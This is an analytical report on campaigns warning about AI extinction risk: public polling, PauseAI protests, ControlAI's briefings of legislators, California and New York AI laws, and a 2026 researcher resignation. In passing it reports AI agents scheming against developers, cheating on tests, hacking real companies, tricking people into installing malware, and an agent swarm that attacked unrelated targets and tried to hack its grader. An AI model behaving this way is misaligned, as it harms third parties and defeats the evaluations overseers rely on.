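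The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range. A few people moving up a range can therefore lift the median by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

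| Had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all. Newcomers' views changed most, presumably because people who knew the arguments had already taken them into account. None of the ten self-described experts became more worried, and two became less worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have learned more from the counterarguments, but two people are too few to show this.

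The audience was also far from typical. People who give up an evening for a talk with this title are already interested, and anyone the title put off stayed home. Before the talk, the median attendee put the risk at about 50%, ten times the median in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left unimpressed, the results overstate how persuasive the evening was.

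Like the Existential Risk Observatory's studies, this one had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from people giving the answer they thought was expected. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure somewhat. Soares also had an interest in the outcome, since he was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits. Their study is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can make interested newcomers more worried, but they did not ask whether anyone did anything afterwards.

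### Reading about doomsday

An experiment with readers who had not sought out the subject had more mixed results. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (June 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found almost no difference. To check that a single reading session could change views at all, the researchers gave another 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. They analysed the 97 who passed a reading test.

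Participants took a more negative view of AI's effect on society after reading the packet. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if this view had changed than if it had stayed the same, a ratio called a Bayes factor. Participants also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. Their views on who is responsible when AI causes harm and on whether AI will replace human workers hardly changed.

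The packet clearly made people dislike AI more, but the results were inconclusive on whether it persuaded them that humans could lose control of AI, the claim closest to the extinction argument. This fits the affect heuristic.

The result on safety testing is less certain than it seems, because the researchers avoided repetition by asking different questions before and after the packet, and gave everyone the two sets in the same order. If the later questions tended to draw more pessimistic answers, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. The question about AI's effect on society does not have this problem. Participants also earned $16.50 and had to pass the reading test, so they read far more carefully than most people read the news.

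These studies compare people before and after a blunt warning, so they cannot show whether bluntness helped. To test that, researchers would have to give one group a softer version of the same argument. The tests that ranked extinction last among campaign messages compared different topics, so they don't show the effect of bluntness either.

### From two protesters to a thousand

PauseAI offers the best evidence on whether blunt warnings lead to action, because it has organised protests since 2023. *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), written by the director of its British branch, explains that the group deliberately focuses on future AI. Anyone who becomes frightened of superintelligence and looks for a group to join will probably find PauseAI. Its name also helps it resist watering down its demand.

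PauseAI is gentler than MIRI in other ways. It prefers a measured tone, to appeal to people who have never protested before, and uses job losses and autonomous weapons to lead up to the subject of extinction. Miller expects progress in AI to persuade the public, so he doesn't see persuasion as the group's main task. He wants PauseAI to give worried people something to do, which would add a sense of efficacy to the fear they already have.

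The London protests have grown quickly from almost nothing.

| Date | Approximate number of protesters |
|---|---|
| First protest, 2023 | 2 |
| Summer 2025 | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | 300 |
| 21 November 2026 | 1,000 |

Several accounts support the February figure. PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300 marchers. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at 300 at its peak, and reported that Pull the Plug, which organised the march with PauseAI, counted 500 over the whole day. A volunteer's account in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) gives the number as "thousands", far more than either organiser claimed. Miller calls the figure of 300 highly uncertain because nobody could see the whole crowd at once.

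Warnings about extinction explain only part of the turnout. Miller estimates that about half the marchers came from Pull the Plug, which campaigns on AI's existing harms. Transformer's reporter met illustrators who said AI was stealing their work, and many people worried about data centres and water. One man mentioned extinction but doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe.

PauseAI's active membership was small too. In the spring of 2026, Miller counted about 20 people who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would reliably turn up when asked. The branch cost around £100,000 a year to run and had money only until the end of June. Its limited funding is weak evidence of how donors respond to its message, because it had relied on PauseAI's global organisation and had only just begun raising its own money.

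Then, in September, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days. Miller credited an insider's public warning, which followed news of AI agents hacking companies. PauseAI had been issuing the same warning for three years, so the wording can't explain the sudden response. This time, the warning came from an insider and followed a summer of real incidents.

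The new members were slower to march than to sign up. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* (2026) reported about 1,000 people at PauseAI's march to Downing Street in November, and Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives the same figure. Miller had earlier estimated that attendance was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, the 300 marchers of February would have become

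300 × 2^(8.75 ÷ 7) ≈ 710

by late November. If the estimate was about right, the surge in September added perhaps 300 people to the march. And if 20,000 people had joined, 1,000 marchers would be only 5% of them, even supposing that every marcher was a new member.

Still, PauseAI's crowd compares well with those for other AI causes. Mills reports that only hundreds came to a march two weeks later by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, which called for AI regulation and a halt to data centre expansion. In the United States, the sign-up page for a walkout on 20 October, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, included an insider's statement that AI could kill all humans. The organisers' 18 partners included a nurses' union, the Women's March and several environmental groups, most of which had not campaigned about extinction before. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally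 Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covered one of the rallies.

The clearest case in which PauseAI may have influenced a company involved a narrower complaint. In August 2025, more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety testing, after the company released a model without giving the government's AI Security Institute early access. The politicians could sign the letter without believing that AI would kill everyone. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model. Miller points out the timing but offers no evidence that the letter was the reason.

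The effect on public opinion is just as hard to isolate. *AI 2027* and the book both came out during the 20 months in which the Existential Risk Observatory recorded a nine-point rise in awareness of the extinction threat, but AI also improved a great deal in that time. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the book's readers went on to donate, volunteer or write to a legislator.

### Fatalism and lost credibility

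Critics of blunt warnings worry that people who think they are doomed will give up. In fear-appeal studies, even messages without an efficacy statement had a positive effect on average, which is somewhat reassuring. But these studies mostly dealt with dangers that an individual can avoid, and the gloomy climate text reduced effort on the tree-planting task. The worry is most reasonable when a campaign predicts extinction and then asks for nothing, or for something nobody thinks possible.

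PauseAI's own plans show how much depends on what people think is possible. In one of Miller's hopeful scenarios, protests keep doubling, a serious but survivable AI disaster alarms the public, a million people march on Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to negotiate a global pause. A sympathetic reader put the chance of continued growth at 50%, of such a disaster at 10%, and of the government responding at 10%, which gives

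0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5%.

Miller objected that the last two are linked, because a government is much more likely to respond after a disaster. He also put the chance of the disaster at 30%. He gave no figure for the response, but if it were 50%, the result would be 7.5%, fifteen times the reader's. A person could reasonably stay at home on the reader's numbers but would have good reason to march on Miller's.

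The other common objection is that extreme claims discredit the whole cause, including groups with more modest demands. One reader of MIRI's strategy complained that Yudkowsky has no good record of predicting how AI will develop, and shouldn't excuse this by saying that the endpoint is easier to predict than the steps toward it. Another replied that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 without being able to predict the weather in two months. That is true, but climate scientists have tested their models against more than a century of measurements, and there are no measurements of superintelligence to test predictions against.

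MIRI replies that hiding its real view would lose it more trust in the long run. Research on protest gives its outspokenness some support. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same British adults before and after Just Stop Oil, a radical climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. An extreme group may make moderate ones look more reasonable, in which case MIRI could help organisations that avoid the word "extinction". But most people in Britain already accepted that climate change was real. Where people still dispute that the danger exists, an extreme claim could make every warning about it easier to dismiss.

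## Persuading legislators one by one

ControlAI, a London campaign group, warns about extinction as bluntly as MIRI does but concentrates on politicians, meeting them in private for about 45 minutes at a time. More than 125 British legislators have signed its statement on AI, and one of them has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which the government opposes. In the United States, California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risks from AI, but both require much less of companies than their sponsors originally wanted.

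### Why a few politicians might be enough

AI's low salience among voters can help advocates as well as hinder them. Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that when voters pay little attention to an issue, the few politicians, officials and lobbyists who do follow it mostly settle policy among themselves. One persuaded legislator can then draft an amendment or question a minister, and may face no organised opposition from voters.

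ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, applies this reasoning to the AI bills in Congress. Voters pay them little attention and the parties have not yet taken fixed sides, so the final wording is still open to influence. Details can matter a lot. Some drafts would have the government license independent evaluators of AI systems, but under proposed conditions that could exclude METR, a nonprofit that already does this work.

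Culpepper's main conclusion, however, was that business usually wins when voters aren't paying attention, because companies have the expertise and the lobbyists. Low salience makes briefings from companies like Google more valuable, as well as those from advocacy groups.

### How a briefing runs

Leticia García Martínez, a ControlAI policy adviser, briefed more than 70 British legislators between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), she recalls that cold-emailing politicians worked better than she expected, provided she kept following up. About 80–85% of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. An MP typically has three to five staff, mostly busy with constituents' problems, so nobody in the office has much time to research AI.

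García Martínez opens by handing the politician the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, with its list of signatories, and explaining who Hinton and Bengio are. If she asserted that AI could cause extinction, the politician would ask her to prove it. Politicians scan the page and sometimes remark that even Bill Gates signed. Some object that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that employees have risked millions of dollars in shares to give similar warnings.

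She then explains how engineers train AI systems and describes an experiment in which AI models schemed against their developers. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them. To show that voters care, she brings newspaper articles and a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87% of Britons said developers should have to prove their systems safe before release. At the end she asks the politician to sign ControlAI's own statement and suggest colleagues who might be interested.

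The obstacles were often practical. One aide thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and that even those were bad. One politician assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. Another interrupted to ask what a single legislator could do about it, since going home "very aware" would solve nothing. After that, García Martínez began suggesting next steps earlier in the meeting, a change that research on fear appeals supports.

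Aides and MPs had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 politicians had signed it by February 2026, as García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Nobody tested a milder statement alongside it, so ControlAI can't tell whether the word put off other politicians.

### What the signatures mean

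Signing the statement commits a politician to less than voting to ban superintelligence would. The statement says that scientists and company leaders have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. It also claims directly that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and it asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy.

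Signatories also have different aims. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads the campaign in Parliament. She told Ahmed (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026) that success would mean official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, but also serious investment in Britain's own AI.

Nearly all the figures come from ControlAI or its allies. The fullest account is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, both members of a volunteer community that works with ControlAI. They report that 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and 48.5% of the politicians who had not already signed did so after a meeting. If all 160 meetings were with people who had not yet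 signed, they would account for about 78 signatures (0.485 × 160), and the other 47 or so would have come from politicians who signed without a briefing.

García Martínez attributes many of the later signatures to momentum. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find, but after 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing colleagues, and the message spread "faster and faster". The totals support this only up to the end of 2025. About a third of the first 70 politicians, or roughly 23, had signed by mid-May, and *The Guardian* reported in December that the total had passed 100. The average was about 11 new signatures a month over that period, but only about five a month from December to the following May. ControlAI may have run out of easily persuaded politicians, or it may have spent more of its time asking existing supporters to speak and table amendments.

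lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest. Their total for ControlAI includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, whereas some of the other totals count only MPs. The comparison is less flattering when restricted to MPs, who made up about half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Months | MPs per month |
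|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's statement | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

ControlAI had only about three people briefing British politicians, and its subject was much less familiar than climate change or Europe. Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask campaign, had at least 120 staff. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs as part of the campaign, which won the Climate Change Act of 2008. Zero Hour has more than four times as many supporting MPs as ControlAI, but its bill has not passed.

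ControlAI says on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. On its American page, it says it has briefed over 100 "members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025. But by lgonza's count, only 18 of those briefed by May 2026 were members of Congress, about 3% of the 535 senators and representatives, and the rest were aides from more than 90 offices. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, credits the group with a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament, where one employee had met about 100 lawmakers.

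### From signatures to a bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel has been the most useful supporter so far. In March 2026 he proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the group worked with him on the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it.

On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI wrote it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The bill would make such development a crime, with penalties that could include prison, and would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. An MP putting an advocacy group's own draft before Parliament is unusually direct evidence of the group's influence. The public warnings from AI company insiders that month can't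 explain the bill, because they began the day Sobel introduced it, after ControlAI had written it.

A law is much further off. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP without a government post make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills rarely pass, because the government controls most of the Commons' time. The government's refusal to support Sobel's bill was already public on the day Sobel introduced it, although Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was considering narrower measures on national security.

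Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Although the insiders' warnings were in the news that week, the group was still smaller than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May.

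In a House of Lords debate in January, one peer asked ministers to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and to prohibit it in Britain (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). García Martínez presents such speeches as proof that politicians now make the argument themselves. The speeches show that some politicians are committed to it, but they do not oblige the government to act.

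Sobel has also called for a less drastic law. That September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which he chairs, recommended a broad AI bill and a single AI regulator (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). ControlAI can't claim the committee's report as a victory, because the committee was concerned with human rights. But a committee's recommendations carry more weight than one MP's bill, and the government has to respond to them.

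### Two state laws and a veto

Legislatures in the United States have gone further than the British Parliament. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe, such as an attack that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill.

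Supporters of California's SB 1047 openly cited the risk of catastrophe. Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it, arguing that it would punish developers for speculative harms, drive companies out of California and discourage the free release of models. Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He said that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

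Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's replacement bill, SB 53. Its supporters talked more about transparency and protecting employees who report dangers. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but lets them decide whether a model is safe enough to release. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, banned unreasonably risky releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after its sponsors agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

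| Bill | Bans release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | Time allowed to report serious incidents | Maximum fine for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training |
| SB 53, signed | No | 15 days | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million |
| RAISE Act, as signed | No | 72 hours | $1 million |

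The California bills alone can't show whether talk of transparency works better with legislators than talk of catastrophe, because what the bills required changed along with the message. The two would also be hard to separate, since nobody could honestly present SB 1047's release ban as a transparency measure.

Several facts suggest that the weaker duties mattered more. The legislature passed SB 1047 despite the talk of catastrophe. That bill already protected whistleblowers, so this part of the later message was not new. SB 53 still refers to catastrophe, which it defines as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it lists a model evading its developer's control among the possible causes. Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it concentrated on the largest developers, but SB 53 does too, so that objection cannot fully explain why he vetoed one and signed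 the other.

New York offers a better comparison. Between June and December, the sponsors and their arguments stayed much the same, and the governor signed the bill once its duties were weaker. Something else could have changed her mind, such as California signing SB 53, which gave New York a text to copy, but it seems unlikely that a new message did.

Arguing for SB 1047 may still have helped its successor, SB 53. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics to advise on an alternative, and Wiener based much of SB 53 on their report. Opposition from companies also softened. Anthropic had said only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it endorsed SB 53. The more demanding SB 1047 may also have made SB 53 look reasonable, much as a radical protest group can do for a moderate one.

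In all three cases, advocates persuaded most of a legislature but still depended on one governor. Britain has a similar problem, since a government with a majority can ignore 70 signatures.

### Lobbyists and election money

Companies lobby the same politicians with far more people. lgonza and the co-author searched official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, while all organisations from outside the industry had 28 combined. Ministers have good reasons to meet the companies they may regulate. ControlAI mostly approaches MPs and peers who are not ministers, but ministers decide whether a bill gets the time it needs to pass.

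García Martínez cites a count of 299 US federal lobbyists employed by Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Amazon's 126 also lobbied on taxes, deliveries and much else, so the figure overstates the effort on AI. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* shows their influence more clearly. In 2023 Ted Lieu, who signed the extinction statement, said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI. The next year, as companies such as IBM lobbied against strict rules, he said that being scared was not enough to justify a law, and he wanted to know exactly which harm it would prevent.

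Companies can also threaten legislators' careers by funding super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. García Martínez reports that technology companies and investors were preparing up to $200 million for two new super PACs before the 2026 midterms. The backers of one, Leading the Future, include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first named target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

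Candidates who favour AI safety rules also have financial support. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs them and is unrelated to the British polling firm Public First. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes tens of millions of dollars spent by June for and against AI.

Election results don't reliably show whether voters reward or punish politicians over AI, because the advertisements are often about something else. Leading the Future's allies attacked Bores over his earlier work for the software company Palantir, which supplies immigration enforcement. Cryptocurrency companies used the same tactic in 2024, when their super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $10 million opposing Katie Porter in California's Senate primary with advertisements that didn't mention cryptocurrency. Porter lost, though she may well have lost anyway.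 Even if the spending changes few votes, it can influence other legislators. A member of Congress who thinks an AI bill could bring $10 million of hostile advertising has a reason to stay quiet, and nobody can count the bills that go unwritten as a result.

Opponents can also point to Anthropic's money. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) describes organisations that warn about AI as backed by allies of a company with an interest in AI regulation. García Martínez's method relies on the credibility of the people giving the warnings. A politician who suspects that one AI company is behind the campaign may discount the whole list of signatories, even though the company's involvement has no bearing on whether the warnings are true.

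### Experiments on politicians

Very few experiments have tested what persuades politicians about AI. The main one is *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), for which Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators on behalf of an AI policy organisation. Some emails contained a story about someone affected by AI, some contained expert information, and others contained only an introduction to the organisation. Legislators were more likely to follow links in the emails with stories or expert information, and stories worked about as well as expertise. This supports García Martínez's mixture of examples and authority. However, following a link is a much smaller step than supporting a bill, and the emails were not about extinction.

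Experiments on other subjects have measured legislators' votes and public support for bills. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for constituents to phone randomly chosen members of Michigan's legislature about an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the chance of a member supporting it by about 12 percentage points. Adam Zelizer randomly gave some state legislators briefings on bills, and reported in 2019 that their colleagues also became more likely to support those bills. ControlAI describes a similar spread in Parliament. But in *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer tested lobbying itself with four experiments in two state legislatures and found no clear effect.

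Constituents' messages have won ControlAI few signatures directly. Its website helps people write to their representatives, and its British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026. lgonza and a co-author estimate that these emails produced between 5 and 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. About half of 45-minute briefings produced a signature. The emails may also have made politicians more willing to accept a meeting, an effect not included in this estimate. A phone call from a voter may be more persuasive than an email based on a template.

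ControlAI could test its method at little expense. It could list 200 politicians it has not yet approached, randomly choose 100 to contact first, and count how many in each group mention superintelligence in Parliament over the next six months. Debate records are public, so the count would not depend on what staff remember or what politicians say to be polite.

### Were legislators ready when the warnings came?

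Advocates sometimes defend early briefings as preparation, on the grounds that a legislator who does nothing after a meeting may act quickly when events make the danger obvious. *The Washington Post* reported in September 2026 that advocates had spent years cultivating allies in Congress. In 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for a programme that placed people with technical knowledge in congressional offices and government agencies. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes one advocate's 50 to 70 meetings with congressional aides in May and June 2023. The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress directly for strict safety laws until it ran short of money. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned that closing would damage relationships with Congress and make the work harder for whoever came next.

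When AI company insiders warned of extinction in September 2026, some legislators already had bills to promote. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Lieu was pushing a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. He had introduced it in July, around the time OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Two years earlier he had said he needed a specific threat, and the incident may have given him one. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, told Politico in 2024 that colleagues were questioning whether advanced AI was so dangerous. By September 2026 he was also promoting an AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

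Lieu's case only partly supports the idea of preparation. He was alarmed in 2023, before most of ControlAI's work, and then became less convinced while advocates were still briefing Congress. Early persuasion may still have made him quicker to return to the subject. Other politicians had heard such warnings and rejected them. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who bring extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same legislator supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save staff from learning the subject themselves.

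The public record allows a rough test. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action in the week of the insiders' warnings. If 50 did so, and the 18 members ControlAI had briefed were no more likely to respond than anyone else, about

50 × 18/535 ≈ 1.7

of the 50 should be people it had briefed. Finding eight or nine would suggest a link, though advocates tend to meet politicians who are already interested, and those politicians would respond more readily even without a briefing. A fairer comparison would set members who accepted a meeting before September against members who had agreed to one but were still waiting for it.

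## The resignation of September 2026 and what followed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 100 million views within days, many times more than earlier resignation posts by AI researchers, but polls show no clear jump in fear of extinction. In the following weeks the heads of the leading AI companies agreed that development should slow down, and six companies made safety commitments to the White House. Company staff and legislators had been pressing for similar steps since the summer, so the warning probably did more to speed up the response than to start it.

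### Before and after 8 September

Calls for a slowdown had been growing inside AI companies for weeks. On 28 July, employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The next day, Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

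Some legislators also acted before Coxon did. On 3 September the lead sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI issued a warning in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), citing AI agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. The same day, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons.

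Coxon resigned five days later. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of training a large model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. Researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. Coxon did not think private companies should make that decision alone.

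Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), soon replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases. The median estimate in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers was lower, at 5% over a much longer period.

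On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

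His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. He still thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 had made little sense then, because models were too weak for researchers to have learned much about alignment from them.

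Other chief executives agreed within hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's promise that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct, according to SmarterArticles, which reports no specific promise from him or Musk.

President Trump rejected the idea. When a reporter asked on 11 September whether extinction concerned him, he said it did not, and that he worried about the United States failing to win in AI. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that on 14 September Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Grech added three days later that neither Altman nor Musk had since spoken up for pacing.

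### Did more people come to fear extinction?

Pollsters asked about the end of humanity several times before and after the resignation, using different wording. According to SmarterArticles, YouGov ran a survey for Yahoo News in October 2025. In March 2026, YouGov asked how concerned people were that "a technology", not specifically AI, would end the human race. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*. Shortly after the resignation, Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico, and the Quinnipiac University Poll followed at the end of the month.

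| Date | Pollster | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo News | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| March 2026 | YouGov | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% somewhat or very concerned |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | *The Argument* | Likelihood that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
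| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico | Risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Released 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

The ten-point difference between the 53% of October 2025 and the 63% of September 2026 can't safely be credited to Coxon's resignation. The 53% and the 27% both came before he resigned, and they are 26 points apart. Fear of extinction is unlikely to have halved between October and June, so most of that gap probably comes from the wording, the answer options, and whether the poll sampled voters or all adults. Effects that large could easily produce a ten-point rise on their own, or hide a real one.

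Politico's 63% also includes the 26% of respondents who called the risk "moderate". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten could reasonably choose that answer but would not call extinction likely. Only 37% of respondents called the risk significant or almost certain.

Quinnipiac did repeat one question exactly, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% of adults said it would do more harm, which Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported as an 11-point rise in under a year. In September the figure was 53%, so this measure had stopped rising before Coxon's post and did not rise after it. However, the question was about daily life, and people can find AI useful for tasks like email while believing it might kill everyone in ten years.

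The results on the pace of development are no more dramatic. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% held this view in an Economist/YouGov survey in May. In October it was 64%, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), but that figure came from an AP-NORC poll, so the difference does not show that people had become less worried. The best sign that concern really increased is YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey conducted on 18–21 September, but the summer's hacking incidents could have raised concern as much as the warnings did.

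In that survey, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious". In YouGov's March survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about technology ending humanity. The gap between the parties grew from 9 points to 24, but the questions differ too much to show whether Trump's remarks persuaded Republicans to worry less.

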